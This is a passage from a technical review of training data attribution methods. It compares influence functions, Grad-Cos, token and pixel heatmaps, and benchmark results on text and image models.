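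A second case shows more clearly why the training text is worth looking at. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and models often answer yes merely because the sentences share words. In the test pairs, every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first, so a heatmap over such a pair can't single out the overlap. Training pairs contain both shared and unshared words, so a highlighted shared word is informative. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose training pairs by the similarity of their internal representations, the top word was a shared one in 72% or 81% of cases, depending on the feature attribution method. Gradient-based influence scores are a more principled way to rank training texts, but they gave less useful heatmaps here, with a shared word on top in only 38% or 40% of cases, compared with 17% for random choice.

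They also found artifacts that nobody had reported. In a classifier for hateful tweets, the top training words included "@", "!", "you" and "white". Masking "white" in test tweets flipped 33% of predictions and masking "!" flipped 8%, compared with 2% for a random word. This confirms that the model relied on these words, but not that it learned to do so from the highlighted training tweets.

Nine graduate students then searched for artifact words that had been planted in film reviews. They identified 47% with the combined method, 32% with feature attribution and 4% with influence scores alone. Most gave up early when they had only influence scores. The study was small, but the 4% figure supports the complaint that a list of influential texts leaves too much for the reader to work out. All of these methods need test examples that already exhibit the artifact, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues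 call building such a set the biggest challenge.

### Newer ways to score tokens

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with sampling. They let the parameters wander at random near their trained values, with a pull towards low training loss, and record the losses on the training and query texts at each stop. The influence of training token i on query token j is

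−Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the two losses. If they rise and fall together, fitting one token better also tends to fit the other, and the score is negative because more weight on i lowers the loss on j. Covariances add up, so the token scores again sum to the score of the whole text. The same recorded losses give the scores for all pairs of tokens at once, whereas EK-FAC needs a separate scoring pass for each token.

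In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the most strongly linked pairs included "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". These examples use correlations, which are easier to compare but no longer additive. The retraining tests covered only whole examples. The method's linear datamodeling score matched EK-FAC's on CIFAR-10 images but was lower on a language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling. The method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models they timed, and about five times slower on the small image network.

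*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) traces generated text back to individual training tokens. The method makes two copies of the trained model, then takes ten gradient steps that lower the loss on the generated text in one copy and ten that raise it in the other. A training token's score is the absolute difference between its log-probabilities in the two copies.

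This reversal has a basis in the influence formula. Because the Hessian is symmetric, moving the parameters along H⁻¹∇f and measuring the change in training loss gives the same product as moving them along H⁻¹∇L and measuring the change in f. Grosse and colleagues used the same fact to score all predicted tokens in a text together. However, the absolute value discards the sign, so it doesn't distinguish tokens that supported the output from tokens that worked against it.

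In one example, a small model given the prompt "Ancient Rome." wrote a sentence containing "centered on the city of Rome". The top-ranked training text contained that exact phrase, and the phrase's tokens had the highest scores. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained models without the top-ranked texts for four generated passages. Removing these texts raised the loss on the passages more than removing the texts chosen by three other methods. They acknowledge that these results do not establish the causal role of the highlighted tokens.

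In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how to combine token scores into a score for the text. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it, so they knew which documents attribution should find. For a fact stated in N documents, they measured the share of those documents that ranked in the top N. As N rose from 1 to 50, this recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, and from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a method that compresses the gradients.

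They traced much of the problem to dilution. Suppose one token in a 100-token document has an influence of 0.7, as "Washington" did in the table, and the other 99 each contribute independent random noise of about 0.1. The combined noise is about 1.0, which is larger than the signal. Averaging only the ten highest token scores removes most of the noise.

The usual loss causes a second problem. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

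∇L(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) · ∇L(log-odds), where L(log-odds) = −log[p / (1 − p)]

At p = 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient. The better the model has learned a token, the less influence the token appears to have, just as a well-fitted training point did in the ridge example. Using the log-odds loss removes the factor. The table gives the recall for a plain product of gradients, with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of irrelevant documents worded like the queries:

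| Tokens in the document score | Cross-entropy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top ten | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The results were less dramatic on real facts. Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents from an older fact-tracing benchmark, retrained the model and measured how much factual accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, the fall for TRAK was 40% with the log-odds loss, compared with 8% without it. With that loss, keeping only the top ten tokens changed the results by at most six points in either direction. The evidence is therefore stronger for correcting the loss than for keeping only ten tokens, and the right number of tokens is not obvious when the correct documents are unknown.

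### Whether the top texts contain the right property

The retraining tests above remove whole texts, never just the highlighted tokens, so the evidence for token heatmaps is indirect. Researchers have tested the ranking of texts more thoroughly.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions retrieve training sentences with the property that a query depends on, such as reflexive pronoun agreement ("The boy hurt himself" rather than "herself"). They trained one model on the full data and another without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which is good evidence that correct answers depended on the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences came from the removed set.

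The results for their largest models, trained on about 5 billion tokens, varied a lot by property:

| Property | Best result for an influence method | Compared with BM25 word matching |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 86% | Better |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negation ("not … anymore") | Up to 51% | Better |
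| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | Worse (BM25 reached 100%) |
| Facts, general text | 35% | Better |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Better |

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, so a perfect score on reflexives is unsurprising when the two test sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself". All the rankings here used the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the incorrect one. An analyst explaining an ordinary output has no matching incorrect sentence to use. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well for three of the properties, including facts, but was insufficient for negation and reflexives.

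Many of the misses were still relevant. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine forms. Relevance is harder to judge for facts. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. A model may learn some facts partly from sentences that mention only one. Retraining without the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by only three to four percentage points, so even retraining doesn't clearly show where the facts came from.

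Some misses seem to come from the scoring. About 22% of the top sentences had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. Grad-Cos scales gradients the same way.

Sindlinger and colleagues describe Grosse and colleagues' results as evidence that influence follows surface features. That fits the 810-million-parameter model but not the 52-billion-parameter one, where the pattern was more abstract. Sindlinger and colleagues used GPT-2 small and medium, each trained once, so their results don't show whether larger models would show the more abstract pattern. The difficulty with facts also occurs in larger models. They cite a 2025 test by Ruis and colleagues that used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting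 a fact reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

Replacing influence scores with a search that takes less compute would change which texts an analyst sees. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Rankings based on gradients, internal representations and word overlap agreed little with one another, and how much they agreed depended on the task. Even methods of the same type agreed only moderately on the full ranking. Two token heatmaps for the same output can therefore differ because they cover different training texts, even if the methods score tokens the same way.

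## What changes when the training example is an image

The token scores in the previous section rely on a loss with one term for each token. An image classifier usually has one label and one loss per image, so its influence score is a single number that doesn't divide naturally among the pixels. This problem comes from the classification task rather than from the use of images. It also arose with the text classifiers of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, and it doesn't arise with vision models that label every pixel.

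### One loss per image

An analyst needs an additional rule to divide a training image's score among its pixels. One option is to take the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. Another is to mask one region at a time and measure how the score changes. A third, relevance propagation, passes a number backwards through the network layer by layer and gives each unit a share of it.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derived the formula for the derivative:

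−∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(train)

The last factor is a table with one row per parameter and one column per pixel, which records how each pixel changes the training gradient. Koh and Liang used the formula to build altered training images that change a model's predictions. They also remarked that the formula can help identify the features of a training point most responsible for a prediction, so Bacha and George are slightly unfair to write that its potential for explanation went unrecognised.

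The rules can disagree, even in the ridge regression from the first section. There, the whole prediction of 2.4 at the test point (0, 3) came from the second feature of the training point (0, 2), which has the label 2. The table gives a new calculation of how that prediction responds to changes in the training point, with the label held at 2:

| Change to the training point | Influence estimate | After retraining |
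|---|---|---|
| Raise the first feature slightly | −1.08 per unit | −1.08 per unit |
| Raise the second feature slightly | −0.72 per unit | −0.72 per unit |
| Set the first feature to 0 (it already is) | 0 | 0 |
| Set the second feature to 0 | −0.48 | −2.40 |

The derivatives are exact, but the larger one belongs to the irrelevant feature. Raising the first feature lets the first weight fit part of the label, which leaves less for the second weight to fit. Masking identifies the correct feature, although the influence function underestimates the effect by a factor of five, as it did for removing the whole point. A derivative map can therefore be accurate about small edits and still mislead someone who wants to know where the model learned a feature.

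A segmenter, a model that assigns a class to every pixel, doesn't need the extra rule if its loss is a sum of one cross-entropy term per pixel. The influence then splits into one share per output pixel, just as it does for tokens. The denoising networks in image generators also have a loss at every pixel. Each share comes from predicting one pixel, but the evidence for that prediction may lie elsewhere in the image. For example, a segmenter may label a brown pixel "horse" because of the head next to it.

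Some segmentation losses aren't plain sums. Torda, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Tracin in Semantic Segmentation of Tumor Brains in MRI, an Extended Approach*, trained a network to outline three types of tumour tissue using the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted mask p and the true mask g:

D = 2 Σ pₖgₖ / (Σ pₖ² + Σ gₖ²)

Every pixel appears in the denominator, so no pixel has a term of its own. The chain rule still gives a sum over output pixels, but each pixel's weight depends on the predictions at all the others. Torda and colleagues instead split the score by tissue type, computing one score for each pairing of a tissue type in the training scan with one in the test scan. Without the split, each of the 207 training patients seemed to influence the others about equally. Splitting the score showed stronger influence between matching tissue types than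 between different ones, but influence still hardly varied from patient to patient.

(Whole-example scores depend on a similar condition. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024) points out that the usual derivation gives each training example a weight, which only works if the total loss is a sum over examples.)

A segmenter also has thousands of outputs, so the analyst must first decide which behaviour to explain. Tam, Vendrow and Madry start with this choice in *Data Attribution for Segmentation Models*. They used the resulting attribution scores to find labelling errors and to select half of the MS COCO training set, a large collection of photographs with outlined objects. Training on that half gave 2.79% more overlap between predicted and true regions than training on the full set.

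### Pixels, patches, regions and concepts

A single pixel means little, so the analyst has to choose a unit that a person can interpret. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations that divide an image into regions from those that divide a class into semantic concepts.

Patches are the easiest alternative to single pixels. Masking patches of 16 by 16 pixels takes 1/256 as many evaluations as masking pixels one at a time, which would also reveal little because the neighbours of a missing pixel carry nearly the same information. Regions can follow the outline of an object more closely than patches. Yao and colleagues form them by grouping patches that are close together and linked by the model's attention. This grouping is another source of error, because if a region merges a watermark with the grass beneath it, we can't tell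 which of them mattered.

A concept such as "stripes" can recur at different places in many training images, so an analyst could add up its influence over the whole training set. Bacha and George name this as their long-term aim. However, a list of concepts drawn up in advance may omit a shortcut that nobody anticipated, while a pixel map could still mark it.

We also need a rule for combining pixel scores into scores for larger units. Suppose a patch has two pixels, one on each side of an edge, with derivatives of +0.3 and −0.3. The sum is 0, which is the effect of brightening both pixels equally. The sum of the absolute values is 0.6, which is the largest effect per unit of brightness change if each pixel can get brighter or darker. If a patch is mostly edges and texture, the signed sum can hide a strong influence. The absolute sum reveals that influence but doesn't show whether the patch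 helped or harmed.

### Small changes and whole replacements

Unlike a word, a pixel can change by a small amount, for example by becoming slightly brighter. Derivatives for text therefore use the embeddings, and they describe a move towards a point that usually doesn't correspond to any word.

Koh and Liang also gave a formula for replacing a training example z with a different version z′. The shift in the parameters is proportional to

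−H⁻¹ (∇L(z′) − ∇L(z))

This is the influence of the new version minus the influence of the old one. The formula needs no derivative with respect to the input, so it suits discrete data such as text. Grosse and colleagues made the same kind of comparison by rewording training sentences and recomputing their influence. But each alternative version needs its own gradient, whereas one derivative covers small changes to every pixel at once.

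*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that small influence-guided edits to training inputs could reliably change image classifiers but had much less effect on language models. This suggests that input derivatives are more trustworthy for images than for text.

For images, this suggests that the derivatives capture effects that persist in real training, at least on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It doesn't confirm that the pixels with the largest derivatives taught the model the class, because accurate derivatives ranked the wrong feature first in the ridge example. The cause of the weaker result for text is unclear. An edited text must consist of whole tokens, so even the smallest edit may be too large for a derivative to describe. Rosser and colleagues also call their language experiments preliminary.

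Language models do respond to larger edits. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to select fine-tuning examples related to declining unanswerable questions. Rewriting the responses in these examples changed four language models' rate of declining more than rewriting random examples did. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. *Small edits, large models* (2026) reports that 125 edits to Wikipedia by a small group of volunteers measurably changed how language models behaved on the edited topics. Neither study tested a token heatmap, but both suggest checking one by rewriting the highlighted passage instead of relying on the derivative.

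### Filling the gap

The network needs a number for every pixel, so an analyst who deletes part of a training image has to fill the gap with something, such as grey, the average colour of the dataset, noise or a blurred copy of the original. In text, a word can be deleted without a replacement, and the shorter text may still be a normal sentence.

The fill used to mask a region matters more in a training image than in a test image. Masking a test image changes the model's output but not its parameters. A masked training image still has its label, so if a grey square covers the horse, training on that image teaches the model to label a grey square "horse".

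The ridge example shows how much the result can depend on the fill value. Filling the second feature of the informative point with 0 and retraining lowers the prediction from 2.4 to 0. Filling it with 0.5, the feature's average over the four training points, gives 2.4 again, as if the feature didn't matter. Filling it with 1 raises the prediction to 3, because the point keeps its label of 2 and a smaller input needs a larger weight to reach it. The exact match at 0.5 is a coincidence of these numbers, but the fill would generally affect the prediction with other numbers too.

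Bacha and George's results suggest a similar problem in a real network. They took training images that scored as helpful for a CIFAR-10 test image, trained for one more step on each, and measured the change in the test loss. Complete images lowered the loss by 0.22 on average. As a control, they kept a random share of the pixels and replaced the rest with the dataset mean:

| Random pixels kept | Average change in test loss |
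|---|---|
| 10% | −0.08 |
| 20% | +0.08 |
| 30% | +0.07 |
| 40% | +0.05 |
| 50% | −0.01 |
| 100% | −0.22 |

The images became harmful when only 20% to 40% of their pixels remained, whereas we would expect their benefit to shrink towards zero if masking only removed information. This is probably because scattered real pixels on a flat background look like nothing in the training set. Comparing two masks with the same fill cancels some of this effect, but not all of it if one mask leaves whole shapes and the other leaves isolated dots.

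For models with a label at every position, *removing the labels* avoids the gap. *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022) does this for models that mark names in text. It defines a segment's influence as the change in test loss if the model had been trained without that segment's labels but with all the words still in place. An analyst could do the same for a segmenter by dropping the labels in one region and leaving the photograph intact. This measures what the model learned from the labels, which may differ from what it learned from the region's appearance. The method doesn't work for a classifier, which has only one label per image.

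Derivatives can be computed without replacing any pixels, but they describe only the effects of small changes. To find out how the prediction would change without the watermark, an analyst has to choose what to put in its place.

### Crops, flips and repeated passes

Developers usually train with data augmentation, which alters each image at random every time the model sees it. *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation* (2023) trained networks with random crops, horizontal flips and random erasing of patches, and counted this as *limited* augmentation. Training also goes through the images many times; *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) reports 410 passes for one CIFAR-10 image generator. The model may therefore never have seen the exact image on which an analyst draws the map.

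That work handles augmentation by replacing the loss on a training image x with its average over the altered versions:

L̃(x) = average over random alterations T of L(T(x))

The influence formula then uses the gradient of this average. The test image stays unaltered because the analyst wants to explain the output for that exact image. A program can only sample the alterations, so the CIFAR experiments used 250 random draws per image. These draws also varied the noise that a generator adds during training.

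The same average can define a heatmap. The chain rule carries the derivative for each altered copy back to the original pixels, so the map from a flipped copy is flipped back before averaging. Pixels outside a crop get zero from that copy. A common scheme for 32 by 32 images adds a border of 4 pixels and then cuts out a random 32 by 32 window. The window can take 9 positions in each direction, and 5 of them include a given corner pixel. That pixel therefore appears in only 25 of 81 possible crops, or 31%. A map computed only on the stored image doesn't account for this and may give a corner watermark too much weight.

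Augmentation affects whole-image scores too. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) found that the influence scores of augmented CIFAR-10 images varied more widely than those of unaltered ones. The paper attributes this to the model having trained on the unaltered images many times in the same form. This is consistent with the ridge example, where a point that the model fits closely has little influence.

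Flips and shifts can also test the explanation itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) considers models whose output doesn't change when the input moves. The scores of the training examples should then stay the same, and a heatmap should move with the image. One common heatmap method failed this test on a picture of a T-shirt. The model gave the shifted picture exactly the same probability, but the heatmap changed instead of just moving with the shirt. Averaging explanations over many shifts makes them more consistent. The paper's guarantees for heatmap methods also require a suitable baseline, the input that stands for "nothing there". Plain grey is a safe choice because it looks the same after any flip or shift.

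Whole-image scores did well on this test in the brain scans. Torda and colleagues found that scores before and after altering the training images had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 for mirroring and 0.93 for elastic stretching. Retraining the same network from a new random seed changed the scores far more, giving similarities of 0.49 to 0.77 depending on the tissue type. The network had trained on mirrored and stretched scans, so a model without that training might do worse.

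### Retraining as a check

Small image models train quickly, so researchers can compare influence scores with the results of retraining. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, the linear datamodeling score for each CIFAR benchmark required 500 retrained models. Some attribution methods also use retraining to compute the influence scores themselves. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) note in *TRAK* that the methods that worked well on deep networks at the time required training thousands of models.

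*Small edits, large models* calls such methods impractical for large language models, and Sindlinger and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as infeasible at that scale. Evidence about attribution in vision is therefore often more direct, but much of it comes from small networks and 32-by-32-pixel images.

Checking a heatmap by retraining is hard even when each run takes little compute. Masking each of the 196 patches of a single 224 by 224 training image in turn, and retraining with 5 seeds each time, would take 980 runs. Masking one patch in a dataset of thousands of images would also usually change the output less than changing the random seed does. A more practical test is to plant the same artificial feature in many training images, so that the effect is large and the researcher knows in advance where the heatmap should be brightest.

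## Gradient similarity: the whole-image score used in vision work

Bacha and George chose Grad-Cos, the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients, over influence functions for the whole-image score. Grad-Cos takes less computation, but they chose it mainly for the training images it ranks highest. In the top ten for one test image, Grad-Cos returned visually similar pictures, while influence functions often returned outliers.

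### Why the same images come first for many test images

Influence functions multiply gradients, so the length of a training image's gradient matters as well as its direction. As with tokens, the cross-entropy gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the image's label. For a horse photograph whose label gets a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. If a photograph of a boat is mislabelled "horse" and the model gives that label a probability of 0.01, the factor is 0.99, which is 99 times larger. The mislabelled boat can therefore outrank a real horse for many different test images, even if its gradient points in a direction almost unrelated to theirs.

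*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured this overlap on CIFAR-10 by taking the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Across these 50,000 selections, influence functions selected only 4,869 different images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511. Relative influence, the paper's alternative, selected about 26,430 different images, whose labels had an average probability of 0.928.

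The outliers have a large effect on the whole model, so they are not simply mistakes in the calculation. Barshan and colleagues also removed the top-ranked training image for each of 100 handwritten digits and retrained a logistic regression. Removing the images chosen by influence functions changed the model's parameters and losses about ten times as much as removing those chosen by relative influence. This broad effect makes the outliers useful for finding errors in the data but poor explanations of any particular prediction.

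### From relative influence to Grad-Cos

Let g_test be the loss gradient of the test image and gᵢ that of training image i. With the sign chosen so that helpful images score above zero, the influence is g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ. Barshan and colleagues looked for the training image that changes the test loss most when every image may shift the parameters by the same amount:

1. Changing the weight of image i by ε shifts the parameters by −ε H⁻¹gᵢ. The length of this shift is |ε| · ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖.
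2. Give every image the same shift length r. The change in weight is then |ε| = r / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖, which is smaller for images with large gradients.
3. The test loss changes by |ε| times the size of the influence. Since r is the same for all images, dropping it leaves the ranking unchanged and gives the relative influence:

   Rᵢ = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ / ‖H⁻¹ gᵢ‖

4. Add damping by replacing H with H + δI. If δ is much larger than every eigenvalue of H, the inverse is close to I/δ. The factor 1/δ appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves Rᵢ ≈ g_testᵀ gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖.
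5. Divide by the length of the test gradient to get the cosine:

   Grad-Cosᵢ = g_testᵀ gᵢ / (‖g_test‖ · ‖gᵢ‖)

For a fixed test image, ‖g_test‖ is the same positive number for every training image, so dividing by it in step 5 leaves the order of the scores unchanged. This division matters only when someone compares or averages scores across test images.

(Bacha and George give a similar derivation, but leave a factor of 1/δ that should cancel. They also keep a minus sign from the original influence formula, which would reverse the order relative to Grad-Cos.)

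A small example shows both changes to the ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 4 and 1, and the test gradient is (2, 1):

| Training image | Gradient | Influence | Relative influence | Relative influence with δ = 100 | Grad-Cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse A | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.20 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
| Horse B | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.50 | 2.24 | 2.11 | 0.94 |
| Boat labelled "horse" | (1, 4) | 4.50 | 1.12 | 1.44 | 0.65 |

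Relative influence moves the boat from first place to last. Heavy damping then swaps the two horses, and the order matches Grad-Cos.

Scaling the gradient differently changes what the score measures. Without division, the score is Grad-Dot, which measures the effect of one training step at a fixed learning rate. Dividing by ‖gᵢ‖ fixes the length of the step instead. Bacha and George also derive a version that divides by ‖gᵢ‖² to fix how much the step lowers the training loss. This version favours images with small gradients, so in the example it would give horse A nearly four times the score of horse B.

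Barshan and colleagues propose a second form of relative influence, which divides the influence by √(gᵢᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ), the square root of the image's influence on itself. It limits the expected change in the model's losses instead of the change in its parameters. With very large damping, its ranking also becomes the same as Grad-Cos's.

### What dropping the curvature gives up

Horse B comes first under relative influence because most of its gradient lies in the steep direction, where the training set already constrains the parameter tightly. The inverse Hessian shrinks that part, and the remaining shift points exactly along the test gradient. Grad-Cos does not account for how tightly the other training images constrain each parameter, so it cannot estimate the parameters after retraining. It describes the direction of a single step from the trained model, and Li and colleagues found that this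 can give a very different ranking.

Bacha and George argue that the approximation is reasonable for large networks, where the Hessian takes a lot of compute to calculate and is often close to having no inverse. That is a good reason to distrust a poor estimate of the curvature, but it doesn't show that the curvature is unimportant.

Grad-Cos also discards the size of the training gradient. This helps in the ridge regression example, where the informative point lost almost all its influence as the model fitted it more closely. The point's gradient still lies along the same axis as the test gradient, so its Grad-Cos score remains 1. But an image can rank first even if another training step on it would barely change the model. Grad-Cos also doesn't work with the common method of finding mislabelled images by their influence on themselves, because every image has a cosine of 1 with itself.

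### The three tests behind the choice

Bacha and George base their choice on Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, who compared 14 scores on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of numbers. They set three minimum requirements:

- **Model randomisation:** Rank the training examples using the trained model, then again using a model with random parameters. The two rankings should have a correlation close to zero, because a score that ignores the model cannot explain it.
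- **Identical class:** The top-ranked training example should belong to the class that the model predicts for the test example.
- **Identical subclass:** Merge the original classes at random into two large ones, for example with cats and frogs in one, and train a model to separate those two. For a cat, the top-ranked training example should still be a cat.

Grad-Cos passed the randomisation test, with average correlations between −0.07 and 0.04 across 13 combinations of dataset and model. Influence functions passed too. The class tests separated the scores much more:

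| Score | Identical class, average | Identical subclass, average | Identical class, small CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 | 0.10 |
| Relative influence (second form) | 0.779 | 0.659 | 0.12 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.701 | 0.403 | 0.71 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.753 | 0.99 |
| Distance between raw inputs | 0.615 | 0.644 | 0.26 |

Hanawa and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to gradient length. Very few CIFAR-10 training images had extremely long gradients, but influence functions and Grad-Dot chose them for test images of many classes.

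Gradient length can't be the whole explanation, because relative influence removes its effect and still scored only 0.12 on CIFAR-10, where random choice would score about 0.10. A similar method that replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, another measure of curvature, scored 0.93. For logistic regression on the same images, the two methods scored 0.13 and 0.99, although the matrices should be equal in that model. The gap probably comes from how the experiment estimated or inverted the matrices. These results are good evidence for scaling the gradients, but weaker evidence for leaving out curvature.

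The identical-class test also favours Grad-Cos by construction. For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that

Grad-Cos = cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are the two inputs, and r and r′ are the model's errors on them, meaning the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from that of the labelled class. With the classes horse, cow and boat, a test horse with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 has r = (−0.2, 0.15, 0.05). A training horse with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has r′ = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the cosine of the two errors is 0.996. For a training cow with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, r′ is (0.3, −0.4, 0.1) and the cosine is −0.88. The labels have largely separated the horse from the cow before the pictures enter the calculation. For two examples with the same label, cos(r, r′) is never negative, and Hanawa and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a deep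 network.

The subclass test is harder, because cats and frogs now share a label. The error term alone scored at about chance, so the 0.753 for Grad-Cos must come from other information in the gradients. But the distance between raw inputs scored 0.644 without using the model, so a good result on this test doesn't show that a score explains the model.

### A benchmark with the opposite result

In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) first obtained results that broadly agree with those of Hanawa and colleagues. Their gradient-similarity score ranks training images by a cosine, but it uses gradients of the class scores instead of the loss. They compared it with influence functions restricted to the network's last layer. In one test, they changed some training labels and checked whether each method could find the changed labels. In another, they added a mark to some training images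 of one class. They then took test images from other classes that the model misclassified once the mark was added, and checked whether the top-ranked training image also had the mark.

| Test | Random choice | Influence function, digits | Gradient similarity, digits | Influence function, CIFAR-10 | Gradient similarity, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical class | 0.10 | 0.107 | 0.979 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
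| Identical subclass | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.975 | 0.480 | 0.841 |
| Finding wrong labels | 0.50 | 0.991 | 0.030 | 0.907 | 0.276 |
| Finding planted marks | 0.03 | 0.000 | 0.977 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

Influence functions found mislabeled images but never ranked a marked image first, while gradient similarity matched classes well and often found the marked images. The CIFAR-10 result for marks comes from only 72 test images, because the network mostly did not use the shortcut.

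In July 2025, Yolcu and colleagues extended the comparison in a new version of the paper, titled *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*. It covers nine methods, including Grad-Cos and their own, which replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine. They used 2,000 test images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Animals with Attributes 2 (photographs of 50 kinds of animal). The identical-class score was now the share of the top five training images that belonged to the predicted class.

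On the animal photographs, Yolcu and colleagues' own method scored 1 on this test. Most of the others scored below 0.2, and they name only three exceptions: representer points (an older method that also explains the last layer), an influence function computed with a different solver, and TracIn. Grad-Cos is not among them, so it appears to have scored below 0.2, whereas Hanawa and colleagues found an average of 0.996. With 50 classes, random choice would score about 0.02, so a score of 0.2 would be well above chance, but most of the images would still show the wrong animal. Grad-Cos also failed almost completely at finding training images with a planted shortcut.

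Compression may explain part of the difference. The animal classifier has about 25.6 million parameters, so Yolcu and colleagues reduced each gradient to 128 numbers by random projection. This adds an error of about 0.09 to the cosine of two unrelated gradients. Among 30,000 unrelated training images, the largest cosine would reach about 0.36 by chance, enough to hide a weaker but real similarity. However, gradient similarity scored 0.868 in the 2024 test on CIFAR-10, where the reported memory use also implies 128 numbers per gradient.

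The training loss may be another cause. When a network fits its training images almost perfectly, the directions of their loss gradients depend on the small probabilities it still assigns to the wrong classes. The 2024 score avoided this by using class scores instead of the loss. TracIn used the loss and the same compression, but it included gradients from earlier in training, when the losses were larger. TracIn was one of the exceptions on the animal photographs, while Grad-Cos and Grad-Dot, which use only the final model, apparently were not. The loss explanation fits these results but is still a guess, since Hanawa and colleagues obtained 0.99 with loss gradients on a 2.2-million-parameter network. Computing Grad-Cos on the animal classifier without compression would help separate the two possible causes.

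An analyst can at least check the labels of the top-ranked images before drawing heatmaps. If most of those images show the wrong animal, marking their most important pixels is unlikely to help.

### Plausibility and accuracy after retraining

The class tests measure whether an explanation looks plausible to a person. Hanawa and colleagues make this aim explicit, worrying that users will stop trusting a correct prediction if the explanation for "cat" is a picture of a dog. The linear datamodeling score addresses more directly the separate question of whether an attribution score predicts what happens after retraining.

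An explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other. Removing a mislabelled boat from the training set may change a horse prediction considerably, even though the boat looks like a poor explanation. Zebra photographs may help a network learn the legs and manes it uses to recognise horses, but a zebra ranked first would fail the identical-class test. Conversely, removing a photograph that closely resembles the test image may have almost no effect if the training set contains many near-duplicates of it.

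Yolcu and colleagues also ran retraining tests, though these concern the test set as a whole. They averaged the absolute attribution scores of each training image over all the test images, then retrained the network on only the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring 10% of the training set. If the scores identify the most useful images, accuracy should be high with the top 10% and low with the bottom 10%:

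| Method | Digits: top / bottom | CIFAR-10: top / bottom | Animals: top / bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | 94.5% / 93.9% | 27.5% / 44.5% | 82.4% / 73.6% |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 98.4% / 74.8% | 35.8% / 63.3% | 59.6% / 78.1% |
| Influence function with LiSSA | 97.1% / 98.2% | 68.7% / 71.2% | 16.3% / 9.2% |

Grad-Cos did better than both influence functions with the top 10% of the animal photographs, even though it appeared to fail the identical-class test. But its top and bottom groups of these photographs gave fairly similar accuracies, which a nearly random selection could also produce. On CIFAR-10, training on the bottom 10% produced a better network than training on the top 10% for all nine methods, possibly because a large absolute score favours unusual images, which make a poor training set by themselves. These results don't establish that Grad-Cos predicts the effects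 of retraining, and they don't consistently support the influence functions.

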